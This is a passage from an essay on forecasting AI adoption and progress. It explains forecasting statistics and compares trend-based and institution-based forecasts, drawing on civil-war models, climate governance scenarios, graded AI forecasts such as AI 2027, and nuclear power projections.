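Here y is adoption in country i in year t, and m is the average over all countries and years. The country effect a(i) is how far country i usually lies above or below that average. The year effect g(t) is how far average adoption across countries in year t lies above or below it. The noise term e is whatever is peculiar to one country in one year. Institutional variables can help predict a, and capability trends can help predict g.

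In this invented example, average adoption is 10% in the first year, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. The variance between years, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is (100 + 0 + 100)/3, or 66.7. Countries typically lie about 6 percentage points above or below the average for the year, which gives a variance of 36. Noise typically moves a figure by 2 points, which gives a variance of 4. If the three parts are independent, the total variance is their sum, 106.7.

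Now suppose that an index of institutional quality has a correlation of 0.8 with the country effects. The square of a correlation is the share of variance explained, so the index explains 64% of the country effects' variance of 36. That is about 23, or 22% of all the variation. Within a single year, the year effect is the same for every country, so the remaining variance is 40 and the index explains 58% of it. The trend explains 62.5% of all the variation but none of the differences between countries.

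An analyst could therefore accurately report either that the trend explains nearly three times as much of the variance as institutions do, or that institutions explain most of the differences between countries and the trend explains none. The shares also depend on the length of the period. If the data covered only the first two years, the variance between years would fall to 25, and the trend and the index would explain similar shares of the total, 38% and 35%. With five years of the same growth, the trend would explain 83% and the index 10%. The index would predict differences between countries equally well in both cases.

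The sum also assumes that better AI raises adoption by the same amount everywhere. More plausibly, institutions affect how quickly a country adopts new capabilities. If adoption grew by 15 points a year in countries with strong institutions and by 5 points in countries with weak ones, a forecast of 10 points for everyone would be off by 5 points after one year and 15 after three. A fixed country effect wouldn't correct this growing error, so the forecaster would need to add the index multiplied by the trend as another predictor. Growth would then depend on the product of the two, so it makes little sense to ask how much of it comes from institutions and how much from capability.

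### Measuring skill

It is easier to explain variation in data one already has than to forecast new data. A skill score measures success at forecasting. It is the share of a baseline forecast's error that another forecast removes:

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecast) / (mean squared error of the baseline)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, or 100%. A forecast no better than the baseline has a skill of 0, and a worse one has negative skill. A forecast's skill therefore depends heavily on the choice of baseline. When adoption is rising quickly, almost any forecast beats a baseline in which adoption stays at its past average, but a baseline in which adoption grows as it did last year is much harder to beat.

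Many institutional outcomes are yes-or-no events, such as whether a regulator approves a medical system this year. The forecaster gives each event a probability, and the Brier score measures the error as the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, but a low score can be misleading when the event is rare. If 3% of countries approve the system and the forecaster gives every country a 3% chance, the Brier score is about 0.03, which looks excellent even though the forecast doesn't distinguish between countries. Its skill, meaning its improvement over a baseline, is zero if the baseline also gives every country a 3% chance.

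Another common measure, the AUC, depends only on how the forecasts rank the cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened had a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### A fair test

A fair comparison needs three forecasts, one using only the trend, one using only institutions, and one using both. It also needs an out-of-sample test, which scores the forecasts on cases not used to build them. To test whether institutions help predict where people use AI, the forecaster can hide all the data for some countries, fit each forecast to the others, and predict use in the hidden countries. To test whether a forecast can predict when use will rise, the forecaster can fit it to the early years and predict use in a later year.

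The table shows the results of both tests on the invented figures, assuming enough countries to estimate everything accurately and average adoption of 40% in the fourth year, as a straight line would predict. The baseline is 20%, the average of the first three years.

| Forecast | Error, hidden countries | Skill, hidden countries | Error, fourth year | Skill, fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 106.7 | 0% | 440 | 0% |
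| Institutions only | 83.6 | 21.6% | 417 | 5.2% |
| Trend only | 40 | 62.5% | 40 | 90.9% |
| Both | 17 | 84.1% | 17 | 96.1% |
| Country's last figure plus 10 points | not available | not available | 8 | 98.2% |

In both tests, adding the index to the trend removes 58% of the error that the trend leaves. The forecast from institutions alone does badly in the fourth year because it doesn't predict the rise in adoption. But a single held-out year is weak evidence about a trend. If adoption had stalled at 30% in the fourth year, the trend forecast would have had no skill, and the forecast from institutions alone would have had a skill of 16%.

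The forecast in the last row does best because a country's own record already reflects the effect of its institutions. The index is most useful where there is no good record to extend, because the product is new, nobody has surveyed the country, or the institutions have changed so recently that the old figures are out of date.

The test could be unfair if the forecaster hides random rows of the data instead of whole countries, because France's figure for one year will reveal most of its figure for the next. It could also be unfair if the forecaster chooses the variables after looking at the hidden cases. Kindel (2016) warns in *Prediction and cross validation*, a set of slides for a Princeton reading group, that selecting variables before validating a model can drastically overestimate its accuracy. The forecaster should also use only figures that were available on the forecast date. Rich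 countries tend to have better-staffed agencies and more computers, so the baseline should include national income. Otherwise, an index of institutions may do well only because it is a proxy for income.

Small sample size is another problem. Fifty countries over three years give 150 adoption figures, but only fifty independent observations of institutions if institutions barely change, and only three points for the capability trend. Tests of safety practice would have far fewer cases, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and a single unusual company could change the result. Capability also differs between these companies in the same year, so a year effect would not fully account for it. A test would have to compare companies with similar models, or at least include each company's capability in the baseline.

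### Evidence from conflict forecasting

No study has run this full comparison for AI. Political scientists have run a similar one for civil wars, which are also rare, have many possible causes and break out in countries with very different institutions.

Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, built a model for a CIA-funded task force to predict civil wars, collapses of democracy and similar crises two years ahead. They identified 141 such episodes between 1955 and 2003, 117 of which had usable data. For each one, they randomly chose three countries in the same region that had stayed stable around the same time. For a crisis in sub-Saharan Africa in 1969, for example, they compared the country's condition in 1967 with that of three stable African countries in 1967. Matching by region and year removes most of the effect of changes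 over time that the countries share, so this part of the study tests whether the model can predict where a crisis will happen, given that one happens.

The team tried many variables and kept four: infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring states, state discrimination against a minority, and regime type. With these, the model correctly classified over 80% of both the crises and the stable cases. Regime type was by far the strongest predictor. The odds of a crisis were about 37 times higher in partial democracies split by factional politics than in full autocracies, other things being equal. The odds in full democracies did not differ significantly from those in full autocracies.

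They also compared their model with the variables, such as income, population, mountainous terrain and oil exports, that James Fearon and David Laitin had used in an influential study of civil war. On the same data, their model correctly identified 82% of the crises, compared with 71% for the Fearon–Laitin variables. AI forecasters would need roughly this kind of comparison, although Fearon and Laitin's list also included cruder measures of democracy.

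Goldstone and colleagues tested how well the model would have served an analyst from 1994 onwards. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they estimated the coefficients from earlier data only and ranked countries by risk using information that was two years old. Of the 21 new crises, 18 happened in countries the model had placed in the riskiest fifth. That fifth also included 233 cases in which a country stayed stable for the year. About 7% of warnings were therefore right, while the chance of a crisis was 1.7% for a country picked at random and 0.3% for one outside the riskiest fifth. This makes the model useful for deciding which countries to watch, but far from able to predict a particular war.

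This test was also easier than it looks. The team had chosen its four variables using data up to 2003, so only the coefficients were out of sample. An early draft of *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) describes a related danger, "second-order over-fitting", in which researchers adjust a model until it does well on one particular test set. The draft recommends testing on data that did not exist when the researchers built the model. A later study of the Goldstone model used newer data. According to PoliSciData's *Political Instability Prediction Model's Accuracy Declined After 2004*, the model's accuracy fell significantly, and the Arab uprisings account for only part of the decline.

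The way researchers measure institutions can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. The political scientist James Vreeland pointed out that the coding of factionalism takes some low-level violence into account, so the predictor might partly measure the outcome. Goldstone's team responded by adding separate measures of protest and violence to the model, and the effect of regime type hardly changed. Someone who rates AI regulators would face the same problem. If they rate an agency as capable because it has just blocked a product, the rating already includes the kind of outcome it is meant to predict.

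*The perils of policy by p-value*, by Michael Ward, Brian Greenhill and Kristin Bakke (2010), reported a more discouraging result. It examined how well two of the best-known statistical models of civil war, Fearon and Laitin's and another by Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, predicted wars, rather than whether their variables were statistically significant. Sophie Panel's *Études statistiques des causes du déclenchement des conflits internes* (2019) summarises the paper as showing that such studies often cannot produce results that help anyone anticipate conflicts.

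A variable can be statistically significant and still be of little use in forecasting. Significance means that the association would be unlikely if the variable had no connection with war, and in a large dataset even a weak association can be significant. A variable that doubles the yearly risk of war from 2% to 4% may be important to a theory, but the best guess for any one country is still peace. Removing such a variable may hardly change which wars the model correctly predicts.

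Kindel later reran both models using cross-validation, which splits the data into groups and predicts each group with a model fitted to the rest. With four randomly chosen groups, the AUC was 0.81 for Collier and Hoeffler's model and 0.74 for Fearon and Laitin's. Both models ranked cases respectably, but random grouping can help a model because the data used to fit it may include other years from the country being predicted.

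In 2013, Ward and colleagues gave the Fearon–Laitin model a harder test by using its risk estimates for 1999 to predict wars from 2000 to 2009. With a warning threshold of 50%, the model caught 2 of 40 new wars and gave no false alarms. With a threshold of 10%, it caught 15 but gave 245 false alarms. Its AUC was 0.65. Its Brier score was 0.03, about the same as an analyst would get by giving every country a 3% chance of a new war every year.

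Part of this poor result comes from the design of the test. Ward and colleagues let each country's probability build up for every year without a war, so Nigeria's rose from 15% in 2000 to 54% in 2004. They compared this chance that a war had started at some point since 1999 with whether one started in that year, which inflates the false alarms. They also used a newer list of wars, so the drop in AUC from 0.74 to 0.65 doesn't measure the effect of time alone. Still, one would expect a drop like this when a model predicts years outside the data used to fit it.

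Panel's own analysis covers 156 countries from 1971 to 2014, with just over 5,000 country-years and 180 new conflicts. Some of its broader set of political, economic and demographic variables have large and significant effects, but the model badly underestimates the risk of conflict and fails to identify the countries most at risk. Panel's review of other research also finds no solid link between political institutions and civil conflict, except possibly for electoral systems. This seems to contradict Goldstone and colleagues, who found that institutions were the best predictor.

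Part of the explanation may be how each study measures institutions. On a scale from autocracy to democracy, the most dangerous regimes are in the middle, next to others that are much safer, so a straight line would miss them. Goldstone's team found them by replacing the scale with five categories. A count of a country's AI laws could fail in the same way if adoption is lowest where the law is strict but unclear, and higher where there are no rules or the rules are easy to follow. But researchers can overfit a model by trying many categories until one works, and the lower accuracy after 2004 is a reason for caution.

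Conflict forecasting is a better guide to predicting where events will happen than when. Goldstone and colleagues found that crises were spread fairly evenly over time, so a forecaster could gain little from a common trend. AI adoption is rising quickly, so a trend can explain much more. The conflict model's accuracy fell only to about 75% when it used information from four years before a crisis instead of two, and that much warning would be valuable for AI. Slow-moving predictors can provide it as long as they continue to change slowly.

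### Governance in climate scenarios

Climate researchers have gone further in accounting for both institutions and technology. Their models can calculate how quickly the world would need to build solar farms or capture carbon to meet a temperature target, but a government may be unable to carry this out. According to IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, research has identified governance as the main source of doubt about whether such scenarios are feasible, yet scenarios have traditionally left it out.

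Andrijevic, Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues (2020), in *Governance in socio-economic pathways and its role for future adaptive capacity*, projected the quality of governance for countries around the world up to 2100. They started with the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which combine surveys and expert ratings on matters such as corruption and the rule of law, and averaged them into a score between 0 and 1. Using data on 173 countries from 1995 to 2015, they then estimated

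governance(i, t) = β₁ ln(GDP per person) + β₂ education + β₃ gender gap + α(i) + γ(t) + ε(i, t)

where education is the share of people with post-secondary schooling and the gender gap is the difference in years of schooling between men and women. The last three terms are a country effect, a year effect and noise, as in the adoption example. The difference is that governance is now the outcome and not the predictor.

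To project the score forward, the team used the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five storylines about the future that climate researchers share. They put each storyline's existing projections of income and schooling into the equation. They also had to decide what would happen to the country effects, which capture things the equation does not explain, such as culture. In the most sustainable storyline, they assumed that all countries would converge by 2130 on a level that a quarter of countries exceed today. In the storyline of regional rivalry, they assumed no convergence. The team chose these assumptions to fit the storylines and did not derive them from the data.

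The results differ widely between storylines. Under regional rivalry, 30% of the world's population would still live in countries with weak governance in 2050, while almost no one would in the sustainable storyline. Even in the optimistic storylines, countries would take at least three decades on average to improve their capacity to adapt to climate change. These projections show what follows from each storyline, but not how likely the storyline is. They also miss sudden collapses. No country's social and economic development declines in any storyline, although Syria's stability, for instance, had recently deteriorated rapidly.

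Andrijevic and colleagues report that income, education and the gender gap predict the governance score well. If so, a governance score may add little to a forecast of AI adoption that already includes income and education. More specific variables, such as whether a health regulator has staff who can assess AI, are more likely to improve it.

In *Fairness and feasibility in deep mitigation pathways with novel carbon dioxide removal*, Gidden, Brutschin and colleagues (2023) built scenarios that include machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air, which countries could use widely because the method doesn't depend on how much land they have. The scenarios also let regions differ in their capacity to cut emissions, based on governance indicators for individual countries. The researchers found that including both features can make climate pathways more feasible and fairer. In its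 account of the work, IIASA concludes that pathways limiting warming to 1.5°C require stronger institutions. As with the governance projections, nobody can yet check these scenarios against events, but they show how a model can make a technology available everywhere without assuming that every government can make equal use of it.

### A combined forecast for AI

The same approach would work for AI. A forecaster would use a capability trend to estimate a range of dates for when a particular use becomes possible, and institutional variables to estimate the chance that a given country then allows and adopts it. The forecaster would then multiply the chances together.

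Suppose, again with invented figures, that a trend in reliability suggests a 50% chance that hospital triage software will be good enough at the start of 2028 and a 50% chance that it will not be good enough until the start of 2030. In country A, the health regulator has technical staff and the law settles who pays for mistakes, so once the software is good enough, there is a 40% chance each year that hospitals start using it. Country B has neither, and the yearly chance is 10%. If the software is good enough at the start of 2028, country A has four yearly chances to adopt it by the end of 2031, and the probability that it does is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%.

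| | Good enough from 2028 | Good enough from 2030 | Date unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, in use by end of 2028 | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Country B, in use by end of 2028 | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Country A, in use by end of 2031 | 87% | 64% | 76% |
| Country B, in use by end of 2031 | 34% | 19% | 27% |

A forecast for 2028 depends mostly on when the software will be good enough, since neither country can use it before then. A forecast for the end of 2031 depends more on the country. The two countries differ by at least 45 points whichever date the software becomes good enough, while changing that date moves the forecast by 23 points in country A and 15 in country B. A forecaster with a limited budget should therefore spend more of it on studying the capability trend for uses that are not yet possible, and more on studying institutions for uses that are already possible or soon will be.

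The forecaster could also split the yearly chance that hospitals use the software into separate chances for use only with a nurse's approval, use only after an outside audit, and use without either. These conditions matter for safety, and a reliability trend can't show which of them hospitals will require.

The yearly chances are the hardest part to estimate. A forecaster could base them on how long each country took to approve and adopt earlier medical software, then check them on countries left out of the estimate. Where institutions might change, it would be sensible to prepare several institutional storylines, as the climate researchers do. Unlike the climate storylines, these should include abrupt changes, since a government can create or abolish an AI agency in months.

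Forecasters can start testing such a forecast before 2031. METR updates its time horizons often enough for them to score predictions about capability every few months. For the institutional part, they can begin with AI tools that are already on sale in many countries. We know when those tools became available, so any remaining error must come from the estimates of who would use them and on what terms.

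## How well have trend-based forecasts done?

Several groups have graded published AI forecasts. Most of the forecasters relied heavily on technical trends but also guessed how companies, governments and the public would behave, so their records contain some evidence about both ways of forecasting.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The most useful record comes from the AI Digest, an online publication that asked 421 people to forecast technical and social outcomes for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the answers. Most respondents had heard of the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. The group was inclined to expect fast progress, since half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

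| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected change as a share of actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
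| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 886% |

In the last column, 100% means the median respondent expected exactly as much change as happened. The starting scores include OpenAI's o3 where it had set a new record, though some respondents answered before the organisers added it.

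The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. It was 7 points too high on SWE-Bench Verified, 13 too low on OSWorld and 20 too low on Cybench. Revenue was nearly twice as high as forecast, and public concern was less than a third of the level forecast for it.

Part of the error on revenue came from an out-of-date starting figure. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were already earning about $6.4 billion a year between them. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. They were extending a trend, but revenue grew faster than they expected, by a factor of about 4.8. A forecaster who had looked up agency staffing or company charters would probably not have come closer.

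On public concern, a forecast of no change would have missed by less than 0.2 percentage points, while the median respondent missed by about 1.4. A few people answered 5% or more because they thought that job losses and worries about AI safety would make the subject a more prominent national issue. Epoch AI suspects that many others just picked a small round number, so this question may be poor evidence about any forecasting method.

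The organisers also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would go from low to medium, 65% for the same step on model autonomy, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would go from medium to high. All three happened. The Brier score of those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question, although three questions are too few to judge by. A fourth question, on persuasion, has no score because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025, a change that capability trends would not have helped anyone predict.

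Some respondents reasoned about institutions when forecasting Cybench scores, and this seems to have made their forecasts less accurate than extrapolating the trend would have. Of the few dozen people who explained their forecasts in writing, many thought that a high score would suggest dangerous hacking ability and bring scrutiny, so labs would avoid reporting one. Epoch AI thinks they overrated this reluctance and also failed to extrapolate existing benchmark trends. It attributes a small part of the error on biological risks to the same misjudgment of company incentives, and a larger part to a technical misjudgment, because respondents did not expect models to give much real help to non-experts.

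### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Daniel Kokotajlo, now head of the AI Futures Project, wrote a much longer-range forecast in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. His essay "What 2026 Looks Like" told a story about each year from 2022 to 2026. He meant it as one plausible path and did not expect every detail to come true.

Early in 2025, a reader picked out and graded 35 predictions for the first three years. Nineteen were right, nine were partly right or ambiguous, and seven were wrong.

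| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The grader spent only about an hour grading, mostly by intuition, so the exact numbers don't deserve much weight. He was most impressed by the predictions about the size of training runs and about revenue covering the cost of training. He felt that specific technical claims did better than claims about wider effects on society, and that Kokotajlo had been, if anything, too cautious about capabilities.

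Kokotajlo broadly agrees about the social claims. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he says he was basically wrong about AI propaganda. He had expected AI-driven persuasion and censorship to spread until liberals and conservatives used entirely separate sets of technology. He also seems to have overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories. He underestimated chatbot use, predicting that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots regularly in 2026. He now puts the number in the billions.

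Kokotajlo's error about propaganda, as he explains it, came from extending a trend in how companies behaved that later reversed. In 2021, he says, many technology companies were openly on the left and were using their moderation decisions to influence public debate. He assumed this would continue, with AI making it more effective, and that conservatives would build their own platforms in response. Instead, many companies became more neutral, and some supported Donald Trump. He is also unsure how large the effect of AI propaganda has been, since the people who run bot farms don't publish their results.

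He did better on another political prediction, that the United States and China would fight over access to chips, though he placed this in 2024 and it began in 2022. So his social forecasts were not uniformly bad, but I would not call the method behind them trend extrapolation. He predicted the technology by asking what the obvious next step would be and drawing on other people's projections of model size, but he had much less to base his political forecasts on.

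### The pace of *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published a second scenario, *AI 2027*. It describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and includes many figures that others can check. The AI Futures Project has graded these figures twice. For each quantity, it estimates the pace of real events relative to the scenario, where 1 means as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

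The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reported the first results. In aggregate, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario would take about eighteen and a half months. The figure depends on the averaging method. Weighting each category of prediction equally gives 58% to 66%, while weighting each individual prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The second method gives higher figures because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule.

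The scenario missed on at least one technical prediction and came close on some social ones, such as company revenue and valuation. It predicted that SWE-Bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion, and one of the scenario's authors later told readers of the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had pulled further ahead. The company's valuation reached $500 billion around October 2025, four months later than predicted. The scenario also predicted that the leading American lab would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the AI Futures Project put the actual lead at zero to two months.

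Even for the METR time horizon, the result depends on the comparison. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the project's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the project's originally published graph, which contained an error.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 70% to 90%, with 75% as a working figure. The rise may overstate how much AI had sped up, because the project had also changed its method. It had dropped its oldest predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmarks on which progress had been slow, and had begun to grade AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models.

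By then the largest error was on how much attention the public pays to AI. The survey the group had chosen to measure this showed no increase, though the group thinks AI has become more prominent and that the survey may have been a poor measure. The clearest miss for mid-2026 was the prediction, in a passage called "China Wakes Up", that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and make computing power a high priority. As far as the group could tell, this had not happened. The same part of the scenario was nearly right about China's AI capability. It put the country's best models about six months behind America's, and a later analysis measured a gap of about seven months.

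The scenario also included one of the few graded predictions about safety practice, and it was too optimistic. It had the leading lab improving its security enough to withstand major criminal groups and disgruntled employees. The AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have not reached that level, mainly because they are not yet secure against their own AI agents.

A pace below 100% is less of a failure than it sounds. The group's forecasts had 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of the co-authors suggests treating the scenario as roughly 80th-percentile fast. If so, the group should have expected actual progress to be slower than the scenario.

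### Errors on the slow side

The AI Futures Project's latest surprise was in the opposite direction. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, they had published a model in which the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. They responded by moving their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher into 2027. METR would not be surprised if the overall rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. But if its estimate is roughly right, a detailed model built on technical trends failed to forecast a technical quantity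 only three months ahead.

Cotra made the same kind of error when she forecast the time horizon, and her forecast proved too low within weeks. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) revisits her prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She had concluded that the prediction was plainly wrong, but then found the case more ambiguous.

The largest formal test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025 it could score 38 of the shorter-term questions. Experts and superforecasters did about equally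 well overall, and much better than educated members of the public, but both groups underestimated AI progress.

They also overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Climate technology may have lagged because it needed permits and subsidies that AI did not, which would support an institutional theory, but the scores alone can't show this because a technology can also disappoint for engineering reasons. The scores do show that neither subject knowledge nor general forecasting skill was enough to keep up with AI. A forecaster who had extended the steepest available capability trend in 2022 might well have beaten both groups on the AI questions.

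### A record in which policy was no harder than research

So far, forecasters have mostly done better on technical questions than on social ones, though the State of AI Report (2026) offers some evidence to the contrary. This annual industry survey ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, a score of 57% with half credit for the partly right ones.

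In July 2026 they broke down the results by topic for the predictions made up to 2024.

| Topic | Number graded | Score, with half credit for partly right |
|---|---|---|
| Industry (adoption, products, company behaviour) | 10 | 75% |
| Policy | 6 | 67% |
| Safety | 3 | 67% |
| Research | 16 | 63% |
| Hardware | 8 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 38% |
| Investment | 4 | 38% |

Predictions about policy did slightly better than those about research, and predictions about industry, which come closest to deployment, did best. This is not the order we would expect if social outcomes were always harder to predict. But the samples are tiny, and if one of the policy hits had been a miss, the policy score would have been 50%. Policy and geopolitics together score 55%.

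The scores also depend on how unlikely the predicted events were. It is easier to predict that a government will publish some kind of AI rule than that a particular acquisition will collapse, and the authors choose events that are unlikely in any given year. They also grade the predictions themselves, though they publish a reason for each verdict.

Their account of the misses is more informative than the percentages, and shows that they were wrong about timing more often than direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. They also predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, which didn't happen within the forecast year but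 did later. The political and technical forecasts were both wrong about timing, and institutional variables would be poorly suited to correcting this because they change slowly.

### FutureSearch's adjustment

None of these records compares a trend forecast with one that also accounts for institutions. The closest thing to a direct test is the work of FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to *AI 2027*.

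In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of their models extrapolates RE-Bench scores until AI matches the best humans on that test, then adds the months needed to close the remaining gaps between the test and real work, such as handling very large codebases. FutureSearch's forecasters put their own estimates into the same model. Each forecaster then adjusted the result for anything the model left out.

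| Forecaster | Median from the model | Median after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2028 |
| Lifland | 2028 | 2030 |
| FutureSearch | 2032 | 2033 |

In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz explains why FutureSearch's dates were so much later. Most of the difference was technical. Compared with the other forecasters, FutureSearch added 39 months: 14 for learning to work without automatic feedback, 8 for complex engineering, 7 for cost and speed, and 10 for other gaps such as communication between AI agents.

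Institutional factors entered the forecast mainly through the final adjustment, which Schwarz puts at about a year. It allowed for government intervention, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, a setback at a lab (such as OpenAI losing a lawsuit over its conversion into a for-profit company), and the possibility that labs would have commercial priorities other than building a superhuman coder. The size of the adjustment is a little unclear, because Schwarz's more exact medians, January 2032 and November 2033, are 22 months apart.

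This is a flawed test of institutional forecasting because the other forecasters also moved their dates later, Lifland by about two years. He has since explained that he was allowing for unknown problems with the model. FutureSearch cited institutions instead, but the two adjustments are hard to tell apart from the outside. FutureSearch also based its extra year on a judgment about what might go wrong, not on a measured institutional variable.

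At first, the later dates seemed more accurate. During 2025 Kokotajlo's median moved back to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032, close to FutureSearch's. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), Kokotajlo attributed his change to a better model and somewhat slower progress than he had expected, not to institutions. In April 2026 he and Lifland moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, largely because METR's time horizon was growing faster and coding agents had done impressive real work for them.

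FutureSearch also reconsidered its forecast that month, but moved it only one year earlier, from 2032 to 2031. It said that the obstacles it had predicted all seemed very real and that the government had become deeply involved, most visibly in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but it doubted that these obstacles would slow development very much. Forecasting a date requires judging both whether obstacles will arise and how much delay they will cause. FutureSearch had been roughly right that governments and commercial pressures would intrude, but had less reason to think that they would delay the technology.

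The other forecasts have since moved further from FutureSearch's. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast when an automated coder, a slightly easier milestone than a superhuman coder, would arrive. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Their November forecasts are earlier still. Nobody has built a superhuman coder by the original definition, so it is not yet clear which forecasts are closer. If one arrives in 2027, FutureSearch's current forecast will be four years too late, and its institutional adjustment will account for only a minor part of the error. If one arrives in 2031, the date alone will not show whether politics or engineering delayed it.

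Future gradings may be even less useful. Until this summer, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. In August it decided that all its forecasts would assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. That makes the forecasts clearer, but if a government imposes a pause, missed dates won't count as errors.

### What the social errors can prove

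Trend-based forecasters have been weaker on social outcomes, mainly revenue, public concern, propaganda and the Chinese government's behaviour. This does not show that institutional variables would have predicted those outcomes better. Epoch AI's simpler explanation for its survey results is that respondents had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from. A better data series alone might have been enough to forecast revenue well.

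The forecasters' guesses about institutions were often wrong too, such as the guess that labs would hide their Cybench scores. A forecast built from measured variables might do better than these informal guesses, but nobody entered one. To predict OpenAI's deletion of its persuasion category, for example, a forecaster could have counted how often companies had rewritten their own safety policies, and used the count to estimate the chance that OpenAI would do so before the end of the year.

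## What does the history of other technologies show?

AI forecasts have track records of only a few years. Nuclear and solar power have been in practical use since the 1950s, and international agencies have projected their growth for decades. Projections made in the 1970s for nuclear power were about ten times too high, while those made in the 2010s for solar power were far too low.

### Nuclear power

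In 1975 the world had about 92 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity, equivalent to about 92 large reactors. *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, which Goodman and Krymm wrote for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), forecast 1,355 GW by 1990 and 3,600 GW by 2000. Actual capacity was 327 GW in the early 1990s, according to *Development of nuclear power plants*, and only 370 GW at the end of 2006.

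Capacity had grown 4.6-fold in the previous five years, and at that pace it would have reached about 190,000 GW by 2000. Goodman and Krymm assumed that growth would slow sharply and drew on national experts, market surveys and government plans, but their forecast was still ten times too high. They knew that institutions mattered and listed licensing, public attitudes and government commitment among the constraints on growth, but they had no way to put numbers on these.

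Their judgment about particular countries was better. They named France and Japan as places likely to meet the conditions for the fastest growth, and an IAEA article from the early 1980s listed both among the few industrial countries where capacity was still growing quickly. Forecasts for the United States were less accurate. The forecast for American capacity in 1980 was 40 GW when made in 1962, 151 GW when made in 1971, and 102 GW when made in 1974. Actual capacity was about 52 GW, so the oldest forecast, made when there was hardly any trend to extend, was the closest.

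Industrial countries cancelled or delayed nuclear plants partly because electricity use was growing more slowly, according to the IAEA (1989). The 1973 report behind France's building programme also overestimated electricity demand in 2000, by 75% according to Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear power. Yet France kept building, while American utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978.

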